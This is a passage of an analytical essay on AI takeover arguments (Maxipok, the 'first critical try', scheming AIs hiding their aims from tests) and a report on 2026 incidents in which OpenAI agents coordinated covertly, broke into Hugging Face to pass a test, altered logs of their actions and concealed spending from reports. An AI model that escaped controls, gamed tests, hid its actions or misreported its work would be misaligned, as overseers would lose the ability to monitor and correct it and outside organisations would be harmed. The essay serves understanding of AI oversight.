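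Soares thought it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something like humans. But he expected it to replace them with an improved copy, which he didn't count as sparing them. They continued the argument under Soares's post *Cosmopolitan values don’t come free*, where Christiano explained that by care he meant respect for what weaker creatures actually want. He thought humans, the only intelligent species anyone can study, devote more than a millionth of their resources to it. He saw no good reason to be confident that AIs, which learn by imitating humans, would be a million times less kind.

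Soares answered that there are many ways to satisfy people's preferences, and most of them end badly. An AI might grant each person's wishes within a small budget, and only the most careful people would avoid ruining themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares give similar examples in the book's resources. An AI might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. It might also hold humanity to the values of the 2020s forever.

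Christiano thought ordinary kindness would rule most of these out. Someone who sees that a creature hates the help on offer will usually try something else, without needing a theory of what the creature would want after ideal reflection. A commenter suggested that a person who didn't trust their own judgement could leave the creature alone. This is a strong answer to the wish-granting example, because an AI that asked people whether they wanted unlimited wishes would find that many didn't. It is weaker against the slow changes Soares had in mind, where people agree to each step but end up with something they would have refused at the start. During the exchange, Soares moved somewhat towards thinking that an AI would keep people alive and warp them.

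Another objection was that an AI with a trillionth of its preferences devoted to kindness might have another trillionth devoted to cruelty. If an AI has 1,000 unrelated preferences, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of favouring human welfare, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent. If each is equally likely to favour cruelty, the chance of at least one cruel preference is also 63 percent. Christiano agreed that an AI might want things that conflict with human preferences. He denied only that it would be completely indifferent and kill people for their atoms.

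Whether a world with a small human reserve counts as partly good depends on how we measure its value. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a philosophy paper about the value of the long-term future, estimates that about 10²² star systems are within reach. A reserve of one billionth of them would contain ten trillion, or more than a thousand for each person now alive. Most people would be relieved to hear that they and their families would live there. Yudkowsky and Soares would call losing the rest a tragedy on a cosmic scale, and Soares cares far more about that loss than about whether humans get a small reserve.

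### Maxipok

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the "Maxipok" rule, which is that anyone who wants to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He defines this as the early extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. A future in which an AI kept a few humans alive as people keep giant pandas would therefore still be an existential catastrophe.

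William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argued against the Maxipok rule in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). In their example, small terrorist groups have gained weapons able to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero, but it would also lower the value of the future by 5 percent, because society would be more authoritarian and less diverse. Following Maxipok would mean choosing the government, because it removes the extinction risk. But if survival without the government is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, the expected value is 0.99 without the government and only 0.95 with it.

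The paper divides the effect of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if people avoid it, with a subscript b for doing nothing special and x for the action:

EVₓ − EV_b = (Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b)

The term (Pₓ − P_b)K_b is the action's gain from making catastrophe less likely, and Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b) is its gain from improving the futures that avoid catastrophe. For the world government, these are +0.01 and −0.05, a net loss of 0.04. Maxipok is reliable only if the second term is nearly always small compared with the first.

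That would be true if nearly every likely future were either close to worthless or close to a very high value, and nobody could move the future out of those two groups. MacAskill and Assadi call this claim Dichotomy. Bostrom himself wrote that the idea of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad.

### Three arguments for a dichotomy

Bostrom suggested that any good enough civilisation will keep improving until it is nearly ideal, as a planet's gravity pulls in anything that comes close enough. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might discover what is morally best and not care, or might avoid learning it so that he never has to change his plans. They also consider the idea that very rich people run out of selfish things to buy and spend the rest on doing good. But some selfish desires have no limit. If many people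 each want to be the richest person alive, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. Others might spend their fortunes on endless temples, sincerely believing that this does good.

Another argument is that value has an upper limit. Few people would trade a world of a hundred billion happy and free people, on a restored Earth with hardly any animal suffering, for a 0.1 percent chance of something even better and a 99.9 percent chance of extinction. If that world is close to the limit, most futures that avoid disaster may be about equally good. MacAskill and Assadi answer that badness seems to have no such limit, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. Bad futures would then differ enormously in how bad they are, and making a terrible one somewhat less terrible could matter more than anything else. On this view, human survival could even be bad on average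 if it carried more than a tiny chance of a hell that filled the universe.

Another argument is that the best use of resources may be more than a thousand times as valuable as nearly any other likely use, so a future that missed it would be worth almost nothing by comparison. The evidence is mixed, and MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, and in one survey more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as the next. But people's sense of light, sound and weight grows much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may work the same way.

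They think even such an enormous gap wouldn't establish Dichotomy, because different groups may control different parts of the universe. If those who use resources in the best way control half of it, and the other half is worth nearly nothing, the future is worth about half the maximum. Raising their share from 50 to 51 percent would then add as much value as lowering the risk of catastrophe by about two percentage points, provided catastrophe was already unlikely. They add that anyone unsure whether Dichotomy is true should expect a spread of values between the extremes. A defender of Dichotomy can reply that the stakes are greatest if the best futures really are thousands of times better, so that possibility should count for more. But by the same reasoning, the possibility that they are billions of times better should count for even more, and so on with no natural stopping point.

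Someone could also defend Maxipok by claiming that the effects of everything except extinction fade over time. MacAskill and Assadi reply that AGI could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying itself and checking each copy against the original. Groups that settle distant star systems might also be able to defend them forever. Even if it succeeded, this defence would justify only preventing the end of civilisation. It would give little reason to work on AI alignment, because AIs that had killed everyone could carry on a civilisation of their own.

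The best defence of Maxipok came from a commenter on *Against Maxipok*, the paper's Effective Altruism Forum version. The commenter argued that most lasting changes for the worse would leave the future less than a tenth as good as it could have been. If so, those changes would themselves count as existential catastrophes, and anyone following Maxipok would already have reason to prevent them.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's own view of value as a product of factors supports this. With ten factors, a civilisation that scores 99 percent on each gets 90 percent of the possible value, while one that scores 70 percent on each gets less than 3 percent. A moderate difference in how well two civilisations choose can therefore put them at opposite extremes. But if each controlled half of the universe, the total would be about 47 percent, and the commenter accepted that such an even split is an exception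 to the dichotomy. The dichotomy is most plausible if a single government or AI ends up controlling everything.

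## One critical try or many

Yudkowsky and Barak disagree about the chances people would have to notice and correct a misaligned AI before it could decide humanity's future. Yudkowsky thinks only one chance really counts, while Barak thinks there will be many, though he adds that humanity could waste them all. Much of their disagreement appears in the comments under Barak's 2025 response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

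### The try nobody can repeat

In point 3 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that developers would have to get alignment right on the "first critical try". One of his examples was an AI that could break onto the internet and build something smarter than itself on the computers it hacked. He also wrote that developers can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems beforehand.

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky often blurs this with a much stronger claim, that people can't learn anything about alignment before the critical try. Yudkowsky calls that stronger claim a misrepresentation of his view in *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence) (2026). He suggests the word "irretrievability" because people keep taking "one shot" to mean "no practice". A commenter explained the difference by saying that if a painter asks whether she will sell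 enough pictures to pay this month's rent, telling her that selling pictures brings in money doesn't answer her question.

Yudkowsky's examples are projects whose builders had prepared extensively. NASA designed the Mars lander Viking 1 so that engineers on Earth could correct its software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery, and the update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, and the engineers never regained contact. NASA lost contact with another probe, Mars Observer, in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Most likely, fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics and had flown earlier probes, but it couldn't fully reproduce that flight on the ground.

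Barak complained that the book describes accidents like these and never mentions the spacecraft that returned safely. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) pointed out that the moon landing succeeded the first time. Engineers manage this by practising in safer conditions similar enough to the real ones. Carlsmith thinks a core part of the worry about AI is that nobody can practise this way.

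A failure can be impossible to recover from without being likely. Yudkowsky also discusses the Maginot Line, the border forts that France began building in 1929, based on the lessons of the First World War. Germany attacked through the Ardennes forest, which French commanders had expected to delay an army by at least three days, and France had no chance to extend the forts. Commenters replied that Germany also had only one try and succeeded. An AI trying to seize power would also be doing it for the first time. But the two sides don't face the same risk, because people who defeat one such AI may go on to build another, and they couldn't recover from losing to any of them.

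In their online resources, Yudkowsky and Soares use a co-worker called Bob to explain why practice may not carry over to the real situation. Suppose you are thinking of making Bob dictator of your country, and you first make him mock dictator of your town to see whether he abuses his power. Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up or deny him the job. As real dictator, he could order the army to intimidate parliament, which he could never have done in the test.

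The comparison shows that good behaviour under observation is weak evidence, but not how weak. Suppose half of all candidates for dictator are crooks, and every honest candidate passes the test. If 60 percent of the crooks are too impatient to pass, a pass lowers the chance that Bob is a crook from 50 percent to about 29 percent. If only 5 percent are that impatient, a pass lowers it to about 49 percent. Much of the dispute over AI is about what share of misaligned systems would give themselves away like the impatient crooks.

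Developers might try to fool a weaker AI into believing that it could take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this tests only an AI stupid enough to be fooled. An AI that hears about a weapon is also in a different position from one that has built it and understands it in detail. Researchers might instead try to read an AI's mind and predict what it would do with a real opportunity, but their prediction would depend on a theory of its mind that nobody had tested in that situation.

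Yudkowsky and Soares compare such a theory to Newtonian mechanics, which made very accurate predictions but fails near the speed of light. The only advance warnings were small anomalies, such as one in Mercury's orbit. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who offer great wealth for an interstellar delivery and will destroy the Earth if the delivery fails. Scientists would have a huge amount of evidence that Newton's laws work, and a regulator would have to refuse them permission because of the anomaly in Mercury's orbit.

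### Which AI would be the critical one?

Some people who deny that there will be one critical try are arguing against the idea that a single AI will suddenly become able to take over. In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, Carlsmith ties the phrase "first critical try" to the first time, if it ever comes, when AIs have a decisive strategic advantage over humanity, meaning roughly that they could kill or disempower everyone if they tried. He distinguishes four kinds of such advantage.

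| Kind | What would be enough for a takeover |
|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI tries by itself |
| Coordination | Several AIs try together, and are able to coordinate |
| Short-term correlation | Many AIs seek power separately within a short period |
| Long-term correlation | Many AIs seek power separately over a long period |

Barak mostly objects to the picture of one AI taking over alone. He asked what "taking over" means, and whether controlling the United States, North Korea, or one company that then kept growing would count. He expects many AIs from different companies, and expects people to use AI to defend themselves. But when a commenter pressed him, he agreed that if all the models built into the world's infrastructure suddenly turned malicious together, they could do almost unlimited damage, quite possibly including human extinction.

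In Carlsmith's terms, that is an advantage through coordination or short-term correlation. It is plausible for copies of a single model, which have the same flaws and may encounter the same trigger on the same day. Having many AIs therefore doesn't by itself give people many tries.

One commenter went further than Barak and denied that developers would ever build a special AI that they had to align on the first try. The comment appears under *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), in which a MIRI researcher defends the book against Clara Collier's review in the magazine Asterisk. The commenter compared AIs to genetically engineered people who become smarter with each generation and gradually fill positions of power. At some point they could seize the world by force, but they would more probably come to run it through ordinary economic and political processes.

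This is closest to long-term correlation. The phrase "first critical try" fits it badly, because people could learn from each generation before the next arrived. But they would have to act on what they learned while they still had the power to. Another commenter replied that the point of no return might come long before any visible takeover.

Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI is ever in a position to take over. He expects the other kinds of critical try to be harder to avoid if people use superhuman AIs throughout the economy.

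Success on one critical try may also lead to another, since developers who align one superintelligence will probably want to build a smarter one. If each generation carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, humanity has about a 60 percent chance of surviving fifty of them. A commenter under *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* noted that the risk has to fall faster than 1/n, where n is the number of the generation, or disaster eventually becomes certain. If the risk starts at 10 percent and halves each time, the chance of surviving for ever is about 81 percent. If it is 10 percent divided by n, the chance of survival is about 63 percent after fifty generations and keeps falling towards zero. Making each generation safer than the last is therefore not always enough.

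### Barak's many Bobs

Barak answered the comparison with Bob by describing a series of Bobs, each given more responsibility than the last. Today's models do short, well-defined jobs as coding and personal assistants. Later ones will do the work of an intern, then of a junior employee, then of a manager who leads teams of other Bobs. One may eventually be the real mayor of a town, and another may run a province. For the book's story to come true, all of them would have to seem perfectly helpful until people made the last ones dictators of the whole world. They would have to hide their intentions perfectly at a time when they weren't perfect at anything else. Barak thinks this is logically possible but highly unlikely.

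He expects misaligned AIs to cause harm that grows with their abilities. In computer security, an AI might first match a top human expert of 2025, then a top hacking team, and later the most capable states. At each stage people would see failures and could study them. He wrote that if catastrophe still came, it would be because humanity "had many shots and missed them all".

The Newtonian example can support him. An object's true momentum is about 0.5 percent higher than Newton's formula gives at a tenth of the speed of light, 15 percent higher at half the speed of light, and 129 percent higher at nine-tenths. Scientists who could send faster and faster test probes would have seen the error grow long before they risked the Earth on a delivery. A developer who releases a series of models is in much the same position, with the important difference that a model, unlike a probe, may have a reason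 to hide what the tests are meant to measure.

The number of AIs in use also supports Barak's case. If 10,000 copies of a misaligned model each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of visibly misbehaving, the chance that none does is about 1 in 22,000. But copies of one model are far from independent, and somebody has to recognise the misbehaviour as a sign of misalignment.

Barak also thinks a misaligned AI would want other things besides ruling the world. If it already controlled a fair-sized company, it could use the company to pursue its own goals. He says that in the book's picture, it would instead keep pretending to be aligned so that a successor could take over everything. That would require it to treat its successor's success as its own.

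Collier expects several tries because she thinks taking over the world is very hard. In her view, AIs could exceed human experts across a huge range of abilities and still be unable to do it alone, partly because engineering a biological weapon may take slow experiments that intelligence can't replace. The outcome in that range would depend on how people and their own AIs respond.

*Contra Collier on IABIED* replies that people may learn something from a weaker AI's failed takeover attempt, but they gain no experience with AIs strong enough to succeed. It gives the example of an asteroid detected late. Earlier spaceflight would help people deflect it, but they would still have only one real chance. In the discussion, however, the researcher agreed with Collier that the book hadn't shown that superintelligence would certainly kill everyone. I think the researcher was right to concede this,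 because the argument from irretrievability is a reason to demand much more certainty before building a superintelligence, but it can't show how likely the attempt is to fail.

Developers may also see a failure and not fix it in time. A commenter in the same discussion pointed to OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes cheated blatantly to score well on a task. The companies knew about this before release, couldn't solve it quickly enough, and released the models anyway, but Collier thought they could have solved it if they had given it priority.

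### What a deception test can catch

In *Continuity Assumptions*, Kulveit gives the example of a developer who keeps testing a model for deception throughout its training. The example depends on there being a period when the model deceives people but is bad at it. During that period, researchers could test a proposed remedy on a model that actually deceives people, and show examples of the deception to people who doubt that deceptive AI is possible. They might also align a system about as capable as themselves and use it to help keep its successors aligned.

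But such tests record only the deception they catch. Suppose the developer runs 1,000 of them at each of three stages. In the first stage, the model tries to deceive the testers 20 times and they catch 18 attempts. In the second, it tries 40 times and they catch 20. In the third, it tries 60 times and they catch 3. The number of attempts has tripled, but the developer sees 18, then 20, then 3, and may conclude that the latest remedy has worked.

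Yudkowsky has roughly this worry about Barak's series of models. In the comments under Barak's essay, he replied that however smoothly AI moves from "before" to "after", what people learn from failures they can survive still has to work when a failure would be fatal.

The need to generalise doesn't mean people will fail to do it. A commenter pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, because the differences between the two places don't affect how it works. Another commenter thought Barak had already accepted the need to generalise and was arguing that people would be able to meet it. The two sides therefore have to argue about whether the difference between a weak AI and one that can take over matters.

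### Hiding before taking over

In a comment on *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, someone whom Barak addressed as Ryan gave the clearest reason to think it does. He described AIs that scheme, meaning that they pretend to be aligned while pursuing other aims. Such AIs may be able to hide this reliably at a much lower level of capability than they need to take over. If so, people can easily study only the schemers too weak to hide it reliably, but alignment methods have to keep working up to the level at which AIs can take over.

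On the earlier scale, where a preschool child is 10 and a superintelligence is 90, suppose an AI can take over at 60. If AIs can't reliably hide their aims until 57, developers will see failures in models almost as strong as the one that could kill them, and their fixes will only have to keep working on models about three points stronger. If AIs can hide their aims from 35, the fixes will have to keep working over 25 points, and every model from 35 to 59 will appear aligned. Ability rises just as smoothly in both cases. If AIs could take over before they could hide their aims at all, developers would have evidence of those aims right up to the dangerous level.

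Schemers below X, which can't avoid detection, may also differ in important ways from those that can, as criminals in prison may differ from those the police never find. Studying AIs just below X isn't much easier, because when the signs of scheming disappear, researchers can't tell whether a remedy removed the scheming or made the AI slightly better at hiding it.

Ryan called this example relatively pessimistic but "not totally implausible". It requires AIs to be patient and fairly well allied, so that a weaker one would let a stronger one take over later. Researchers might get around this by deliberately creating schemers whose goals conflict with other AIs' goals. These schemers would have more reason to take risks or to confess in exchange for a deal. Ryan thought people would probably be able to study scheming before it became dangerous, but that this could easily go badly. Barak agreed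 that scheming and collusion are among the hardest things to study, but still expected to learn something useful about them from current and upcoming models.

Another commenter under Barak's essay showed how a smooth rise in power can produce a jump in behaviour. Suppose an AI's estimate of its chance of taking over rises by one percentage point per day, and it will try only when that estimate reaches 23 percent. It behaves well for 22 days, and its developers get no more time to learn after that. A very cautious company might make the AI overestimate its chances by five points. The AI would then try on day 18, with a true chance of 18 percent, and the company would probably survive and could study what had happened.

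The same trick is nearly useless against a more patient AI. If the AI waits until it is 99 percent confident and has been fooled into overestimating its chances by five points, its attempt still has a 94 percent chance of success. The commenter doubted that a company would know the AI's threshold or be able to measure its confidence, but also noted that an AI might follow a quite different rule, such as trying a little harder each day as its chances improved. That would be a foolish strategy and would give people many warnings.

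Barak replied that this treats the AI as a single thing that cares only about escape and takeover. He argued that with many copies from several companies, even AIs that calculate correctly would sometimes try and fail, unless they regarded detection as infinitely bad. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who led work on the scenario *AI 2027*, agreed with Barak that progress would be fairly continuous, but thought it would also be fast. He didn't expect people to catch an AI and shut it down after it had seized its own company's data centre or talked the company's leaders into trusting it. He said that if he expected this to happen repeatedly before any AI could succeed, he would think people had several opportunities to learn. Some AI agents have since broken into outside organisations' computers, but those incidents were much less serious than the ones he described.

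### Whether two years would be enough

Even when people can see a failure, they need time to learn from it. The commenter on *Continuity Assumptions* who expected people to waste two years reasoned that researchers were already developing pieces of an algorithm that, once assembled and scaled, would go from preschool level to superintelligence in perhaps a year or two. The commenter thought that the safety problems that then appeared would have no easy solutions, that a year or two would be too short to find and implement difficult ones, and that competition would rule out a pause.

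Kulveit thought there was a decent chance that developers would stop at or before human-level AI. A small AI disaster might already have convinced people that the technology was dangerous. AIs might also become good at manipulating people before they became generally intelligent, which could frighten people into acting. Companies already earning a lot from more limited AI systems might feel less pressure to race for AGI. The first two scenarios depend on people responding well to an alarming event, and Kulveit gave no evidence of how often they do.

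Barak discussed a still faster case, in which AIs train their own successors. If one model takes eight months to train, the next might take four, the one after that two, and so on, so all the later models together would take only eight months. If a round of repair takes six months, as in the earlier example, researchers who discover a fault in the first model as soon as it is trained would finish repairing it just as its second successor finishes training, two months before the whole series is complete.

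He doubted that progress would be this fast. New chips and data centres take time to build, and he saw little evidence that developers could gain many more factors of ten from existing hardware through better methods alone. He expected AI to help maintain the present rate of improvement, not to cause an explosion. As evidence that there would be a long series of intermediate models, he cited measurements by METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AIs can complete. He said this length was roughly quadrupling every year.

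That figure now looks too low. The UK AI Security Institute (May 2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, put the doubling time at 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, or roughly a sevenfold increase every year. The trend is still smooth, so it supports Barak's claim that there will be intermediate models, but it leaves less time to study each one.

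### Tests that models recognise

Barak asked Yudkowsky's side what evidence from current AIs would change their expectations. One commenter wanted near-zero failure rates on tasks within the models' abilities, such as refusing only the right requests, not deleting whole codebases and never lying in their written reasoning. That commenter would also have accepted a complete human understanding of GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model by today's standards. Another warned that researchers who try to drive a failure rate to zero will count every reduction as progress.

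*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a September 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, shows why this warning matters. The researchers, who included Barak, trained OpenAI's o3 to follow principles against "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. On 26 sets of tests unlike those in its training, the model's rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent.

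They also looked for signs in the models' written reasoning that the models knew they were being tested. In an experimental training run, this evaluation awareness rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent. The researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less frequent, so they couldn't rule out that it explained part of the improvement. An AI that recognises a test is in the same position as Bob in the mock dictatorship.

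To see how much this could distort the results, suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and misbehaves 5 percent of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises 2 percent of tests, developers will measure a failure rate of 4.9 percent. If it recognises 20.6 percent, the level the researchers found, developers will measure about 4 percent, so the tests would miss only a fifth of the problem. At 90 percent recognition they will measure only 0.5 percent, although the model is no better aligned. The rise in recognition is more worrying than the level, particularly as a model may recognise a test without writing that it does.

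The study supports both sides. Researchers found a tendency to act covertly in models far too weak to take over, as Barak would expect, and they noticed that awareness was confusing their measurements. But a coauthor told Barak in the comments that by default the rate of observed misbehaviour would fall to zero, which would look like progress. Companies have commercial reasons to train away the misbehaviour they can see, whether or not they have fixed its cause. The coauthor also thought developers would tolerate some misalignment in a model that was useful enough.

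Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026) reported that AI systems working as alignment researchers mitigated all ten failures they were assigned. This is evidence against the view, which Barak attributes to the book, that an AI is either too weak to help much with alignment or too dangerous to trust. It could also weaken the two-year objection. If automated researchers cut a six-month round of repair to a week, a two-year transition would allow about 104 rounds instead of four.

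Ten successes out of ten is a small sample. Even if the targets were a random selection of similar failures, AI researchers could still be unable to mitigate about a quarter of them. Somebody also had to know about each failure before making it a target, so the result is little evidence about failures that an AI has learned to hide.

Faster repair could even make hidden failures harder to find. If automated researchers judge each fix by tests that the models recognise as tests, a hundred rounds of repair may make a model very good at passing them while its failures stay hidden. A way to check an AI's aims without relying on its behaviour would help more, which is why a commenter under *Irretrievability* placed much of their remaining hope in interpretability. If researchers could see a plan forming inside an AI before it acted, they could survive and study a failure that would otherwise have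 killed everyone.

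## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents as a test of learning from failure

Barak expects misaligned AIs to cause growing but survivable failures, which developers can correct in time for the next generation of models. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that such failures will happen, but they expect the corrections to stop working on much stronger systems.

In 2026, AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, broke into the systems of several outside organisations. The break-ins alone do little to decide between the two views, because they are consistent with both. Suppose the chance of visible failures by this stage was 90 percent under the continuous view and 70 percent under the all-or-nothing view. Someone who began evenly divided should then move only to 56 percent in favour of the continuous view. How developers responded and whether their repairs lasted are more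 informative.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August, the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find weaknesses in software and turn them into working attacks. An agent proves success by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had left off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full ability. An internal research model, which OpenAI did not intend to release, drove most of the activity, and agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

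The test's designers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident.

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. After the agents did otherwise, it invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to investigate their behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched had worked out how to leave messages for one another. These agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack. One agent organised much of the work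 and sent out hundreds of assignments.

It took the agents less than four hours to find a way to produce the flag for any task, according to a summary with the same title (Greenblatt, 2026). But they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained by cheating. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand this scorer, not to steal answers. OpenAI put more weight on the search for solutions, which it called a primary driver. On either account, the agents broke in to pass a test. They gained nothing by it, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag.

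Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their task. One decided against running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then treated another agent's "GO" as permission and continued. Others refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

These agents adopted goals from one another, which weakens the argument that many copies of a model will give people many independent warnings. This was a small and clumsy example of the coordination that Carlsmith worries about. The agents also blocked each other's work and ignored each other's requests to pause.

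The incident better fits Kulveit's prediction that models would go through a period of deceiving people clumsily. Agents researched ways to alter the records of their own actions, and succeeded in altering parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated. All the alterations that Wijk and colleagues saw were small. But they had six days at OpenAI to examine more than a thousand very long transcripts, and left much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. More successful deception would have been harder for them to find.

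### How OpenAI found out

The first signs came two months earlier. On 8 May, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that needed files from the internet, which it couldn't reach. It tried to get past the barrier and failed. On 12 May, another agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet, and around that time a team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity.

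On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using shared software as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents' activity brought the software down on 4 July. OpenAI then took it offline, blocked several of the routes that agents had used, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

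Agents had a new message board and access to the internet by the next day. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Many of them stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not determine, and the attack died down. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The following day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Another alert on 19 July prompted OpenAI to investigate its own systems, and on 20 July it found evidence that the intruder was its own agents.

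OpenAI therefore took nine days to connect its agents with an attack that had begun on 11 July. Its staff had first seen agents reaching the internet almost eight weeks before it made that connection. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described several warning signs that the company had missed or failed to act on. OpenAI admitted that some of them should have led to an earlier response, and said the leaders who handled the July outage hadn't understood why the message board mattered.

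The early July repair lasted about a day. It closed particular routes but left the agents as ready as before to look for new ones. OpenAI later found that unauthorised communication and complex cheating had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and that the training had rewarded the cheating. This supports the pessimists' claim that developers will patch what they can see and leave the cause in place. But the people who made this repair didn't yet know what had happened, so its failure is weak evidence about repairs by people who do.

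On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's systems. Barak hopes that developers will learn from each model's failures before the next model arrives, but in this case the next model's agents also benefited from the earlier failures.

### Other companies and other victims

Other companies had similar failures. Anthropic and Meta have said that their AI systems hacked into places they should not have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Anadolu Agency reported in July that three Anthropic models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, in incidents dating back to April. METR has documented dozens of other cases of misbehaviour across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident,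 METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log such cases systematically and independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, including how training produced the agents' motives.

Outsiders also found break-ins that OpenAI hadn't made public. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) described a September report on attacks against Australian government websites, an American data site and the University of New Mexico. The researchers thought that OpenAI's agents might still have been active that month. By 26 September, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about misaligned activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

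On 16 November, California sued OpenAI. The state alleges that OpenAI told state investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The figure counts losses of control, which need not be successful attacks, and no court has tested the claim. OpenAI replied that the state is singling it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. If the state's numbers are right, other developers could have learned from only about a third of these failures.

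### The pauses and what came between them

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests on 20 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the internal model that drove the attack. In August, OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it trained and tested models on a smaller scale. On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

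These pauses count against Yudkowsky's story of managers who hear that a model may be deceiving them and carry on anyway. OpenAI's managers did stop work, which delayed the company's research and came at what it called significant cost. But they had to explain a public attack on another company, while the managers in Yudkowsky's story have only a researcher's warning.

Another OpenAI agent escaped on 20 September. It exploited a configuration error during a training run, gained limited access to the internet and contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for two hours before human reviewers stepped in. Under a rule OpenAI set in August for its most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the rule applied to this alert, the response took about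 four times as long as allowed.

OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models again. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that late that month the company also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its leading model, because it wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". OpenAI was also dissatisfied with how the model reported its work to users. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI had learned what to look for, but also evidence that a newer model still had a form of the fault that had appeared in July.

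OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause and no longer allowed the models access to the internet. Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses they found. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company added that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether they could find a more difficult one.

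Outside researchers were not yet able to confirm the repairs. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had fixed everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Inc. Russia reported in November that OpenAI would give METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo could study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI could withhold some material.

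Some unauthorised behaviour was less dramatic. *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) described a research agent that spent test cryptocurrency without permission and left the spending out of its report. Such a failure does little harm and is easy to study once somebody finds it, but a user who relied on the agent's report would not have known about it.

### Which safeguards have worked

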